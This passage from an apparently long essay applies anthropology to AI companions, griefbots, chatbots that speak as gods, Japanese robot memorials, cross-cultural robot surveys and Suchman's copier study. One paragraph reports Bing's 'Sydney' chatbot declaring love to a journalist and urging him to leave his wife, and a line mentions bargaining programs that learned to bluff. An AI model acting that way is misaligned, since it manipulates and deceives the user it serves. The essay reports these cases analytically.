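Slavery shows the reverse. Owners in the American South could sell enslaved people, and the law refused to recognise their marriages. When slavery ended in 1865, their legal standing changed enormously, but their capacity to think and suffer did not. The abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, pointed out in an 1852 speech that Southern states punished anyone who taught slaves to read. No state had such a law for farm animals. These laws guarded against something only a thinking person could do, even though slaveholders denied enslaved people the standing of persons.

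Douglass's argument also shows when a relationship is good evidence of a mind. The laws against teaching enslaved people to read would have been pointless if they could not have learned. In other cases, one can ask how differently the relationship would have gone if X had no mind. Suppose someone thinks X is as likely to have a mind as not. If people would treat X as a person 90 per cent of the time if it had a mind, and 80 per cent of the time if it did not, then learning that they do so should raise the estimate only from 50 to 53 per cent. If X itself does something that is 90 per cent likely with a mind and 10 per cent likely without one, the estimate should rise to 90 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why X's own behaviour is usually better evidence than how people treat it.

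Even the other party's behaviour can mislead if it has another explanation. A medium's words may come from the medium rather than a spirit, and a language model's reports about its own feelings may reflect the human writing it was trained on. The Malagasy charms offer less evidence, since people would make offerings to them, quarrel about them and accuse their owners of fraud whether or not a spirit was present.

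### What fieldwork contributes

Ethnographers can still contribute much to the study of other minds. People who hunt peccaries for a living have watched them in more situations than a visiting scientist could, and an ethnographer can record what the hunters have seen separately from how they interpret it. Other researchers can also test some of what hunters say, as biologists did with the honey-hunters' claim that honeyguides respond to a traditional call.

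Fieldwork can also reveal that a researcher's own question is peculiar. Graeber sometimes asked his Malagasy friends questions like "what's the chance the van will leave in the next ten minutes?" These made no sense to them, even to those who spoke European languages. He came to see giving odds on everyday events as a strange habit of putting an exact figure on how much one doesn't know. A survey that asked villagers to rate from 0 to 10 how likely it is that a spirit has feelings might collect plenty of numbers without measuring anything the villagers thought, though probability could still be useful for studying spirits in other ways.

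### Leaving the question open

Many researchers avoid the question of what the other party is like by adopting methodological agnosticism. In 1967 the sociologist Peter Berger recommended "methodological atheism", which meant explaining religion without bringing in gods. The scholar of religion Ninian Smart preferred agnosticism, in which a researcher describes how people deal with a god without affirming or denying that the god exists. Viveiros de Castro's position is similar in practice, but he thinks anthropologists should not ask the question at all, whereas an agnostic accepts that it has an answer and leaves it out.

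The rule lets an atheist and a believer use the same description, and informants may speak more freely to someone who isn't waiting to correct them. It also discourages researchers from claiming to know things their methods could not have shown.

The main drawback of agnosticism is that some explanations depend on the question it leaves open. If a charm really kept hail away, that would be the obvious reason farmers trusted it; otherwise, a researcher would have to look for other reasons, such as the rarity of hail or the reputation of the charm's owner. An agnostic can describe the farmers' trust but cannot say which kind of explanation is right. Researchers also apply the rule selectively. An ethnographer who suspends judgement about the spirit in Ratsizafy's charm does not suspend judgement about whether Ratsizafy owned a charm, and the rule does not specify which claims it covers.

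It is also a rule for describing people, not for deciding how to act. Gow could analyse the conversation about boiled water without taking a side, but the mother had to give her baby one kind of water or the other. Similarly, if people who deal with a being that may be able to suffer wait to find out whether it can before changing how they treat it, they are in practice acting as if it can't suffer.

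## Chatbots as companions, the dead and gods

Many people turn to chatbots for company, comfort or advice about their lives. Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI* (2026) cites a study in which more than a quarter of US adults, and nearly 40 per cent of those under 50, used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that surveys children's use of technology, estimated in 2025 that 52 per cent of US teenagers used AI companions at least a few times a month (quoted in Knox 2025). In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute found that a third of its sample had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and nearly one in ten did so every week (Otago Daily Times, *Cuddling up to the computer*).

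The figure for US adults could include both a man who asks a chatbot how to word an apology and a woman who calls one her husband. The British figures are more useful because they separate weekly users from people who may have tried it once. Replika, an app on which people design a character to talk to, reports more than 40 million users, but companies' totals often include everyone who ever signed up. Researchers have to talk to users to learn what they do with a companion and what they think it is.

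### Training a partner

Cearns studied romantic relationships with AI for *Ex machina* (2026), an article about break-ups and breakdowns. People often described "training" their partners. They write a description of the character, correct replies they dislike, and tell it about their day, but they do not adjust the model itself, as developers do. The app can store some of this and add it to the text that the model continues, so the next reply is more likely to sound like the partner the user has in mind.

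Users said that they changed too, in how they became attached, communicated and understood themselves. Cearns compares this mutual adjustment with Haraway's account of people and dogs. The comparison fits the users well, since they pick up new habits, but it fits the companion less well. A dog comes to training with its own wants and may refuse a jump because it is tired, whereas a companion starts from a character that its user and developer wrote.

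Many users like this control. The sociologist James Muldoon interviewed people with AI companions for his book *Love Machines*. One of them, a young American named Derek, created a companion after a break-up during the pandemic and was soon talking to it for 12 hours a day. He called it a better friend than his human friends because it was always available and they never quarrelled. Sophia, a 22-year-old student in China, wanted a partner she could customise completely. People quoted in Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* were relieved not to have to worry about being judged or burdening anyone. These users haven't mistaken a program for a human being. Sophia preferred her AI boyfriend partly because he was unlike people in real relationships, who she complained are "multidimensional".

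### After an update

Users have limited control over their companions because a company controls the model. Hollis (2026), a doctoral researcher in psychology, studied a middle-aged autistic businesswoman she calls Andrea, who had a six-month relationship with a Replika companion named Xander. Andrea lost Xander when a software update corrupted the chatbot. Hollis found Andrea through a Replika forum in May 2025 and corresponded with her by email and direct message until October, keeping a log of her own part in the exchange.

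An update can do this because a companion has at least two parts, the model and the stored text about its character and past conversations. If the company replaces the model, the new one works from the same text but writes in a different style, so the companion may keep its name and memories but lose its jokes and warmth. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), a mixed-methods study from the University of Toronto, found that updates could disrupt a companion's behaviour. Users tried to preserve the relationship by writing instructions for how the companion should behave, or by moving it to another company's system.

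Users who move a companion to another platform by copying its description and saved conversations treat it as a character that any sufficiently good model could play. Others mourn a companion after its model is replaced, even though its name and conversations remain, and so treat it as a way of responding that only the old model had. The two groups can agree about everything the software does and still disagree about whether the companion has gone. When the developer of an app called Soulmate shut it down, most of the 58 users who described the experience regarded the shutdown as a literal or metaphorical death. Yet most of them coped by saving their companion's personality to recreate it on another platform, and they often planned for the end together with the companion.

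Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *“Death” of a Chatbot*, examined forum posts about companions that people had lost through updates, safety measures, shutdowns or their own decision to leave. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their categories from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. Users reported grief comparable to losing a human, and no platform had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. Forum posts can't show how common such grief is, because people who weren't upset by an update have less reason to write about it. Andrea's case can't show this either, but Hollis's six months of letters give a much fuller picture of one loss than a post can.

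### From persona to person

A companion starts as a persona, a consistent character with a name, a manner and perhaps a past. An audience has no obligations to a persona played by an actor. The title of Courtney Handman's 2026 article, *Making persons out of personas in human-chatbot relationships*, presents a person as something people have to make. Its subtitle, "the work of hearts in the age of mechanical reproduction", plays on an essay by the German critic Walter Benjamin, who thought that a painting has a special presence because it exists in only one place, and that copies lack this. Companions have a similar problem, since the same model may be acting as a partner to thousands of other people at the same moment. Only the history of their conversations belongs to one user alone, which helps explain why people go to such trouble to save it.

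A persona can also begin to seem like a person when it appears to be hiding something. In February 2023 the journalist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of the parts of ourselves we conceal. The chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. A language model can produce a hidden self as easily as a polite one, especially when a user asks about it, so these replies need not have come from a real self beneath the polite assistant.

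People were trying to identify hidden speakers long before chatbots. When someone speaks in trance, listeners may try to work out which god or spirit is talking. A chatbot's mistakes can strengthen the impression that someone is there, because a reply that breaks character seems to reveal whoever is behind the character. There is a simpler explanation, as there was for the bargaining programs that learned to bluff. The model has just switched to another persona.

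### Chatbots modelled on the dead

A griefbot is a chatbot that imitates a dead person. Its makers give a language model the messages and other records the person left behind, and have it reply as that person might. In *Kinship through code, personhood as node*, Cearns argues that griefbots are meant to recreate a "core self", an essence that belonged to the person alone. But the records come from the person's relationships with other people. A woman writes differently to her daughter than to her boss, so griefbots built from the two sets of messages would sound like different women. Cearns connects this with the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's argument that people in Melanesia think of a person as made up of relationships.

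A person may still have a core self. A woman may be impatient with everyone, for example. But her messages to her daughter can't show which of her traits were constant and which belonged to that relationship.

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried such a chatbot herself. Her mother, Harriet, had died of cancer in 1968 after hiding the illness from her. The New Republic's *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* describes how Turkle's research associate gave ChatGPT her memoir and told it to play Harriet. It could refer to their summers at Rockaway and the Christmas lights they had gone to see although they were Jewish. When Turkle asked whether her mother was safe in the afterlife, it described a quiet, warm morning by the sea. The words sounded wrong to her, sentimental and full of clichés. She knew her mother wasn't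 speaking, but she could not look away, and went on to ask why Harriet had left Turkle's father.

Turkle's reaction is good evidence that a griefbot can hold someone's attention without deceiving her. The experiment is also an extreme example of Cearns's point, because the chatbot's material came from the daughter. The chatbot could repeat what Turkle had written about her parents' separation or make up something plausible, but it had no access to anything Harriet had kept to herself.

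Some mourners do not want an accurate copy of the person who died. Muldoon met a grieving daughter who had built a gentler chatbot version of her difficult mother. The daughter could decide when to talk to it and what kind of mother it would be, which makes griefbots different from many of the dead whom ethnographers have described. The Trobriand *baloma*, for example, visited at harvest and expected food.

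### A voice from nowhere

Users who design their companions tend to treat them as equals or as something to look after. The American anthropologist Webb Keane is interested in people who look up to a chatbot. His book *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025) compares new dealings with machines to much older ones. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Webb Keane, "Animals, Robots, Gods"*, people sought the favour of oracles before they consulted ChatGPT, and married nature spirits before they had robot boyfriends. Keane uses the word "metahuman" for a being with superior powers but no body or definite social position, such as a god.

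His argument starts from how conversation works. "I" means whoever is speaking and "you" means whoever is being addressed, so a reply containing both words puts the user in a conversation with someone, whatever she believes about software. The chatbot also takes turns, giving answers that fit what she has just written, and she interprets them as she would a friend's, by working out what the speaker must have meant.

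But she cannot see any speaker. She can judge a human adviser's advice partly by the person's face, job and possible interest in selling her something, but a chatbot gives her none of these clues. It also draws on more text than she could ever read, and she cannot see how it arrived at its answer. According to UC Santa Barbara's *From Talking Tools to Metahumans* (2026), the announcement of a lecture by Keane, people and metahumans have always addressed each other on similarly unequal terms. So when a chatbot gives an uncannily apt answer, the conversation already resembles a consultation with a god, and the user may start to treat it as one even if she had never believed in divine machines.

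Whether she does so depends partly on what Keane calls her semiotic ideology, her assumptions about what signs are, who can produce them and what they reveal about their source. If she thinks only a mind can produce fluent sentences, she will infer a mind, while a programmer who has watched a model produce fluent nonsense will not.

In *Worshiping at the altar of AI*, published by the University of Michigan, Keane mentions the oracle at Delphi in ancient Greece. The historian Herodotus tells how King Croesus of Lydia asked the oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus read the meaning he wanted into these words, attacked, and destroyed his own empire. People can read vague advice from a chatbot in the same way, though they can also ask the chatbot to clarify what it means.

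That possibility weakens the comparison, because the user also has power over the chatbot and can ask for another answer, reword the question, or instruct it to be more cheerful. The Azande repeated their questions to the poison oracle, but they could not change its character. Some of Keane's earlier evidence is also out of date. In a 2023 essay in *The Spectator*, Keane and Shapiro argued that chatbots encourage magical thinking by speaking in certainties and never offering sources or links. Many chatbots now search the web, link to what they find, and list alternatives. A user who checks the links is relying on the sources rather than on a mysterious voice, but one who never opens them may trust the answer even more because they are there.

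Software can seem godlike even when it doesn't converse with people. Cearns cites the scholar of religion Beth Singler on people who feel "blessed by the algorithm", such as an Uber driver whose app has sent him a good customer. The app has power over his income and gives no reasons, which may be enough to make it seem godlike. He may also be joking. Keane's argument would be easier to assess if researchers gave people identical advice in two forms, one that spoke as "I" and one that read like a printed leaflet. If people followed both equally, the pronouns would matter less than he thinks.

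### Asking Krishna

Some chatbots play the role of a god. The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, is a conversation in which the god Krishna advises Arjuna, a prince who cannot bear to fight his own relatives. Several developers have made chatbots called GitaGPT that answer users' questions based on the text. An article on the Israeli website Madan reports that Vikas Sahu, a business student from Rajasthan, built one as a side project and had 100,000 users within a few days. He then made chatbots for other scriptures and gods, and left his degree to look for funding.

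GitaGPT's hundred thousand users in a few days show that many people were curious, but not how many thought Krishna was answering. Some may have used it as a quick way to search the text. The evangelicals Luhrmann studied had to practise before they could recognise God's replies among their own thoughts. A godbot's reply appears on the screen, so users can skip that training, but they still have to decide whose reply it is. *Spiritual Chatbots in Uncertain Times* examines this more directly. It draws on time spent with product managers and other staff at a company that makes chatbots for spiritual wellness, conversations with users, and observation of how those users dealt with different personas.

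In *Are you there, AI?* (University of Michigan, 2023), Keane discusses the danger of giving chatbots moral authority. The Gita is a good example, because Krishna tells Arjuna to fight and readers have argued for centuries about what this permits. If a man asks for advice about a "battle" with his brother, a teacher who knows him can tell whether he means a lawsuit or violence, while a chatbot may know only what he has typed. He may also find the chatbot harder to argue with if it answers as Krishna than if it answers as a commentator on Krishna. This second danger would remain even if every answer were sound, because it comes from the chatbot speaking as a god.

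Keane compares the chatbot to a god or an oracle. In *Virtually Shamans*, Hau and Krause-Jensen (2025) argue that the user resembles a shaman, because the user goes between ordinary life and an opaque realm of computation. They compare the special techniques needed to write a good prompt, the text a user gives the model, to ritual.

The comparison partly fits people who collect prompts that are supposed to work and pass them on without knowing why. But an Amazonian shaman usually goes to the spirits on behalf of other people, who depend on his skill and may fear it, whereas most people consult a chatbot for themselves. An office worker whose colleagues bring her their requests because she "knows how to talk to it" is a closer match. Prompts are also easy to test, since she can run the same request a hundred times with the word "please" and a hundred times without it, then count the good answers.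 If the word makes no difference and she keeps using it, the habit has become something like a ritual, or is simply politeness.

### "A relationship needs two people"

Turkle thinks most of this language concedes too much. Her book *Artificial Intimacy*, published in September 2026, opposes the growing reliance on chatbots for friendship, love and therapy. "A relationship needs two people," she says in an interview, *Fostering Relationships Despite the Prevalence of Technology* (McDiarmid 2026). She considers what people have with a chatbot a projection or a fantasy. In *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?* (Harvard Gazette 2026), she calls the use of the first person "the original sin of chatbots", because no "I" is there. She says that when you get up from the conversation, the chatbot doesn't care whether you cook pasta or kill yourself.

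Turkle and Keane largely agree about how the attachment arises, and both think the word "I" plays an important part. Turkle's explanation also fits what Cearns's users said about training. She learned from children's robotic toys and digital pets that "we love what we nurture", and people who train a partner put a lot of work into it.

In 1984 Turkle published an argument she had recorded among children on a beach, which helps to clarify the other cases. Robert, aged seven, was playing noughts and crosses against an electronic game called Merlin. A friend had taught him a winning strategy, but Merlin forced a draw, and Robert accused it of cheating and threw it in the sand. The other children debated whether a machine could cheat without knowing that it was cheating. "Knowing is part of cheating," said Jenny, who was six. Their debate raised a question about Merlin, whether it knew anything,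 and a question about the meaning of a word, whether cheating requires knowledge, which they could not have answered by watching Merlin.

The dispute over chatbots combines the same two questions. Whether a chatbot cares about its user is a matter of fact. Part of Turkle's answer is easy to support, because an ordinary chatbot does no work on a conversation between messages and so cannot be worrying about the user then. It is harder to establish what, if anything, goes on in it while it replies, and users' attachment to it does not help settle this.

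Whether a relationship requires care on both sides depends on how the word is defined. Anthropologists generally use "relationship" for any lasting pattern of dealings, so Bird-David can write of the Nayaka's relationships with hills. Turkle reserves the word for something mutual. Her phrase "two people", taken literally, would exclude even a relationship with a dog, though her point about caring would allow one. If Turkle called Andrea's six months with Xander a one-sided attachment and Cearns called them a relationship, they could still agree on everything Andrea did and felt.

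They might also disagree about its worth. The psychologist Anat Perry says in the Harvard Gazette podcast that people want someone who actually shares their pain. Many do, but Sophia asked for a partner who would meet her needs, and she may not have wanted one with needs of his own. People could know everything about the chatbot and still disagree about whether it is sad to want a partner like that.

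Turkle's claims about harm, however, are empirical and do not depend on what anyone calls the relationship. According to WBUR's *If an AI bot says 'I love you,' does it mean it?* (2026), she concludes that chatbot companionship is bad for people at every stage of life. She thinks it erodes empathy, isolates users from family and friends, and removes the conflicts through which people mature. She also told McDiarmid that users lose the ability to listen, because with a chatbot they only need to talk. Her evidence comes from observing dozens of people over several years. This method is good for discovering how harm might happen, but less good for showing how often it does, or whether people were withdrawing from their friends before they found a chatbot.

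Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that people felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot designed to be caring than before. He calls the relief temporary, so his result doesn't contradict Turkle's. A chatbot could ease someone's loneliness every evening and still leave him worse off after a year. Derek's account fits both findings, because the friend who never quarrels with him comforts him but gives him no practice at quarrelling. To find out which effect matters more, researchers could randomly assign people to use a companion or do without one for several months, then ask their friends, who would not know which group anyone was in, whether they had become better or worse company.

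## Japanese robots and the claim that animism makes machines acceptable

Writers on technology often say that Japanese people accept robots as companions more readily than Europeans and Americans do, and that religion explains why. In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Gygi quotes Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, who wrote in 2006 that the Japanese enjoy having robots around partly because Shinto teaches that the world is full of sacred beings called *kami*, and that robots share in this sanctity. Others credit Buddhism, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote in 1981 that robots have the Buddha-nature, the capacity for enlightenment. Christianity supposedly makes people less accepting of robots. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image and gives them dominion over other creatures, so a machine that resembles a person seems to violate this order.

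For this claim to be true, Japanese people must accept robots more readily than Westerners do. They must also be more inclined to see objects as alive or as having souls, or at least less inclined to set humans apart, and this difference must explain their acceptance of robots.

### A memorial for 109 robot dogs

In the spring of 2018, a Buddhist priest named Ōi Bungen held a memorial service for 109 robots at a temple in rural Japan. *Toward an Affective Sense of Life* (White and Katsuno 2021) describes the robots, each the size of a small dog, standing side by side on a three-tiered altar while about fifty people watched. Ōi chanted from the Lotus Sutra and moved along the row with prayer beads to free the robots' spirits from their mechanical bodies. A small humanoid robot called Palro recited the closing sutra.

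The robots were AIBOs, which Sony began selling in 1999. Sony stopped making them in 2006 and also stopped repairing them, which distressed owners who thought of them as family. Norimatsu Nobuyuki, a former Sony employee, started a company to repair them, and its staff call the repairs "surgery". The company needed parts from robots that could not be repaired, but owners found it hard to give these up, so Norimatsu asked Ōi to hold a service first. After each ceremony, Norimatsu's staff, who outnumber the owners present, pack the robots into boxes and take them away as "organ donors".

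The service fits the popular claim in some ways. People in Japan have held rites for worn-out sewing needles since at least the Edo period, which began in 1603, and Ōi's prayer for the robots includes the statement that "there is no difference between inanimate and animate objects". But Ōi said that he finally understood his teachers' doctrine that mountains, rivers, grasses and trees all have the Buddha-nature through AIBO, by feeling rather than thinking. In his case the robot made the doctrine believable, whereas the popular claim is that such beliefs make robots acceptable. His prayer also mentions "the spirit seemingly within the machine", and the Japanese wording leaves open whether there is one.

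Ōi joked constantly. When White and Katsuno pressed him on how AIBO had taught him so much, he smiled and replied, "Divine mercy." The two anthropologists kept trying to sort out contradictions in what people told them, but the people enjoyed the contradictions and laughed. A technology consultant named Matsunaga said he thought his possessions had spirits "because I want to think so". White and Katsuno came to see amusement as part of how people care for these robots, much as laughter was part of how Yukaghir hunters dealt with spirits. Ōi's jokes therefore don't show that the service was insincere, nor does the chanting show that everyone there believed spirits were leaving the robots.

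Monks at Kōdaiji, a Zen temple in Kyoto, worked with roboticists to install a robot preacher called Android Kannon Mindar. It represents Kannon, a bodhisattva, or being who helps others towards enlightenment, and it teaches the idea of emptiness in the Heart Sutra. The head monk, Gotō Tenshō, had first wanted to recreate the historical Buddha with machine learning, but engineers at Google and Microsoft told him that this was not yet possible. Gotō regards the android as an updated statue, since statues have always helped to spread Buddhist teaching. He and his colleagues also said, usually with a chuckle, that nothing could express Buddhism better than a robot with no attachment to its body. Neither the comparison with statues nor the joke requires anyone to think that Mindar is alive.

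### Designing a "sense of life"

Sony's engineers wanted AIBO to seem alive, a quality they called *seimeikan* ("sense of life"). They thought it depended on surprise and charm as well as lifelike movement. They rewrote the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics so that AIBO would love its owners but sometimes say nasty things to them. They also gave it four stages of growth, from infancy to adulthood. They considered making it die but decided this was a bad idea for an entertainment robot, though owners themselves treated AIBOs that broke down as dead.

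Some of AIBO's apparent personality came from its faults. The anthropologist Kubo Akinori, whose fieldwork Gygi draws on, describes a meeting of owners at which an AIBO walked up to a paper screen, stopped, looked around, and pushed its head through. Its owner attributed this to its reckless character, though its developers would probably have blamed a sensor. AIBOs also seemed to dislike some people, whom they ignored because the software handled the pitch of their voices badly. The owners found AIBO an "enigmatic existence", though they did not say that it had life.

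Gygi argues that an object can seem most alive when it resists us. Gell, whose attitude did not come from Shinto, expected to feel betrayed if his Toyota ever stranded him at night. In *Technological Animism*, Kathleen Richardson uses the title phrase for the uncanny personhood that people find in humanoid machines. She did her main fieldwork among roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the phrase is not specific to Japan. The American anthropologist Anne Allison uses a similar term, "techno-animism", about Japan. Gygi objects that her term presents an ancient belief as the foundation of modern gadgets. He prefers to study the techniques that priests, engineers and owners use to make particular things seem alive.

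Some people like robots because robots have no inner life. At one event, a disabled person wept with joy because an android called ASUNA looked at them steadily. This person worried about what humans were thinking when they stared or looked away, but ASUNA had no hidden judgements. A friend of Gygi's found small dancing robots cuter than children or animals because the robots had no ego. The popular claim does not cover these cases because it is about people welcoming robots as fellow living beings.

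### An old tradition or a recent one

Many Japanese roboticists support the popular claim that animism makes machines acceptable. Šabanović (2014), in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, reports on fieldwork that began with four months at a Japanese research institute in 2005 and included interviews with 25 researchers at other laboratories. A professor at Waseda University told her that people in Japan can easily think of minds in stones, trees or artificial things because "we have a strong animism idea". Šabanović did not ask about culture directly, but she acknowledges that being an English-speaking visitor prompted people to explain theirs. She found similar statements in their publications, so they were not saying these things only for her benefit.

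The history is less favourable to the claim. At the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, organisers displayed mechanical dolls from the Edo period as forerunners of modern robots. These dolls had been fairly obscure until the 1960s, when people began citing them to rebut the charge that Japan's technology came from elsewhere. In the 1930s, popular pictures in Japan showed robots as threatening machines from abroad. Shinto was already old by then, so it cannot by itself explain why friendly robots replaced threatening ones.

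In the early 1980s many Japanese factories held consecration ceremonies for new robots, but they stopped as robots became common. Geraci himself reports that the "animism" disappeared once the novelty wore off. Gygi adds that the picture of Shinto as an ancient, egalitarian nature religion owes much to Japanese intellectuals of the 1970s to 1990s, and that very little is known about early Shinto.

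In 2010 the American anthropologist Jennifer Robertson called robots "living things within the Shinto universe", but she has also criticised the Japanese government's reasons for promoting them. According to the Japan Society's review of her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, she analysed a plan by Prime Minister Abe's government for robots to provide care and companionship in an ageing country short of workers. She found similarities to wartime propaganda and called the plan "advanced technology in the service of traditionalism". One of Šabanović's informants said that robots have succeeded in Japan partly because immigrants make people there nervous. *Staging the Robot*, based on 14 months of fieldwork in Japanese and British laboratories, reports that promoters portray care robots as already safe and reliable while often overlooking the views of their intended users.

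Government promotion is another possible explanation for any fondness for robots in Japan. Roboticists' remarks about animism are weak evidence that animism causes it, because roboticists have funders and customers to persuade. Government promotion does not rule out a religious influence, though, and even a recently invented tradition can affect people who grow up with it.

### What the surveys found

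Early surveys did not find that Japanese people were especially fond of robots. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave a questionnaire to 53 Japanese people, 24 Dutch people and 19 Chinese people living in the Netherlands, most of them students. The Japanese were significantly more worried about how robots might affect society. The researchers suggested that people who see robots more often know more about their limits. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, found that Americans had the least negative attitudes.

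These samples were small or unusual. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots* (2008), a master's thesis, points out that researchers had often recruited people at robot exhibitions, who presumably liked robots already. The published version, *Does Japan really have robot mania* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008), compared staff at an American and a Japanese university, using both direct questions and implicit measures, which infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words or pictures. The Japanese staff had much more experience of robots, but on the implicit measures both groups associated humans more strongly than robots with pleasant things, and robots more strongly than humans with weapons.

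In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022), Diana, Kawahara and colleagues found a similar split among 669 people in Japan and the Netherlands. Japanese participants were more positive when asked directly, but implicit measures showed no difference between the two groups. Perhaps Japanese people have learned that liking robots is the expected answer. Implicit measures may also miss considered opinions, which matter more when someone decides whether to buy a robot.

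*Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (Ikari, Sato and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of these comparisons and the most direct test of the religious explanation. It surveyed 1,802 people in the United States and 1,979 in Japan. Participants read 13 short scenes, such as someone firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods or telling a robot it was too ugly to stand at an entrance, and rated how acceptable each was. Japanese participants objected more, by 0.54 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would object more than a randomly chosen American about 65 per cent of the time.

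The researchers also measured animism, using statements such as one about handmade objects acquiring part of their maker's soul, and anthropocentrism, the view that humans are the most important beings. For each measure, the table shows the gap between the countries and the change in concern for robots associated with an increase of one standard deviation, after adjusting for factors such as empathy, age and gender.

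| Measure | Gap between countries | Change in concern, US | Change in concern, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animism | 0.02, Japan higher | −0.07 | +0.19 |
| Anthropocentrism | 0.34, US higher | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Religious belief | 1.07, US higher | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Experience of robots | 0.01, US higher | −0.14 | −0.08 |

Americans and Japanese were equally animist, so the level of animism can't explain why the Japanese showed more concern. Familiarity can't explain it either, since the two groups reported the same experience of robots, and people with more experience showed slightly less concern. Ikari and colleagues call anthropocentrism the main driver of the difference. But if Americans are 0.34 standard deviations more anthropocentric, and each standard deviation lowers concern by 0.22, anthropocentrism accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.54 difference, or roughly a seventh, even assuming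 the association is entirely causal.

Religion may still affect whether animist feelings lead to concern for robots. In Japan, people who saw more life in objects were more concerned for robots, whereas in the United States they were slightly less concerned. The researchers left out questions about divinity in nature because these were too specific to Shinto, and defenders of the popular claim could object to this. But the remaining questions cover souls in objects, the part of animism that should matter most for robots.

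The difference may extend to machines without bodies. PsyPost reported in 2025 on *Cultural Variation in Attitudes Toward Social Chatbots*, a study by Folk, Wu and Heine. East Asian participants who imagined talking to a chatbot expected to enjoy it more than Western participants did. Greater exposure to chatbots did not fully explain the difference. If the difference holds across East Asia, Shinto cannot be the whole explanation, because Shinto is a Japanese tradition.

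### Owners and respondents

"Acceptance" covers several attitudes, which is one reason the surveys seem to disagree. Someone can worry about what robots will do to society, as Bartneck's Japanese participants did, and still think it wrong to shoot one. Fieldwork can show further differences that a rating scale would miss. Ikari and colleagues asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how far the average robot has consciousness. Matsunaga might choose a high number because he likes the idea, and Ōi because he thinks everything has consciousness, but only Ōi's answer would express a doctrine. The memorial also helped owners part with robots whose components other owners needed, which no questionnaire about attitudes would have revealed.

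But White and Katsuno worked with prominent enthusiasts, and Kubo with people who had already bought an AIBO. Fieldwork with such people can't show how common their attitudes are in Japan, or whether they are rarer elsewhere. Nearly 4,000 questionnaires showed that Americans probably don't see less life in objects than Japanese people do, though someone who had read only Ōi's prayer might reasonably have guessed that they do. Sony also sold AIBOs in the United States, so an ethnographer could spend time with American owners and find out whether they mourned their robots in much the same way without a priest.

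## Studying AI systems and the people who build them

Sony's engineers decided how the robot dog AIBO would behave before any owner took one home. Since the early 1980s, anthropologists have worked in laboratories where engineers make such decisions and studied what the engineers assume about the machines' future users. Some anthropologists now want to study the machines with the same methods, for example by interviewing a language model.

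### The photocopier with a built-in adviser

The American anthropologist Lucy Suchman worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California. Customers had complained that a large photocopier was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices and saw that they were confused, but she was too confused herself to work out why. So she filmed people using the copier for the first time, now with an "expert help system", a computer that displayed instructions on a screen. Many worked in pairs, so she could hear them tell each other what they thought was happening.

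Suchman (1985) explains in *Plans and Situated Actions* that the adviser asked users what they wanted to copy, chose a procedure, and showed them one step at a time. It could not see or hear them. Its sensors detected only a few changes, such as a closed cover or a page in the feeder, and the designers assumed that anyone who caused the right change was following the plan.

In one session, two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. Older copiers took one page at a time, but the one they were using needed all the pages at once. The table uses the same four-column format as Suchman's transcripts of her films.

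| What the machine could not detect | What it could detect | What users saw | Designers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| They plan to copy the pages one by one | They load page one | An instruction to press Start | The document is loaded |
| "So it made four of the first?" | They press Start | Four copies, and an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| They think it is time for page two | They take out page one and load page two | The instruction to remove the originals again | A page is still in the feeder |

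The users took the second instruction to mean page one, which they had already removed, so they waited for the machine when it needed them to act. Anyone standing beside them would have understood the problem when they asked about "four of the first". Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path, because the mistake went unnoticed when it happened. She also described false alarms, in which users tried to correct a procedure that was working properly. Two people who wanted five copies of a bound document thought something had gone wrong when they got only one, but the machine had to make a single loose copy first.

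Suchman thought the designers had confused a plan with the action it describes. She compared a European navigator, who charts a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk in Micronesia, who heads for an island by responding to wind, waves and stars, and can't describe his course. She argued that all action is more like the Trukese navigator's, even when people have a plan, because they have to work out the details as they go.

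Language models remove part of this difficulty, since a user can type "So it made four of the first?" and get an explanation. But a model still has no access to what the user doesn't type or show it. In *Nonhuman situational enmeshments*, Klowait and Erofeeva (2026) used video to study people working with ChatGPT, and found that they treated it sometimes as a partner in conversation and sometimes as a document.

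### What engineers leave out

The copier's adviser was one of many expert systems, programs that applied rules that engineers had collected from specialists such as doctors. Diana Forsythe, another American anthropologist, did fieldwork among these engineers from the 1980s. In *Knowledge acquisition for expert systems* (1989), she and Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, found problems with both the engineers' technique for interviewing specialists and their idea of what they were trying to collect. Malinowski had a similar difficulty in the Trobriands, where general questions about rules produced useless answers.

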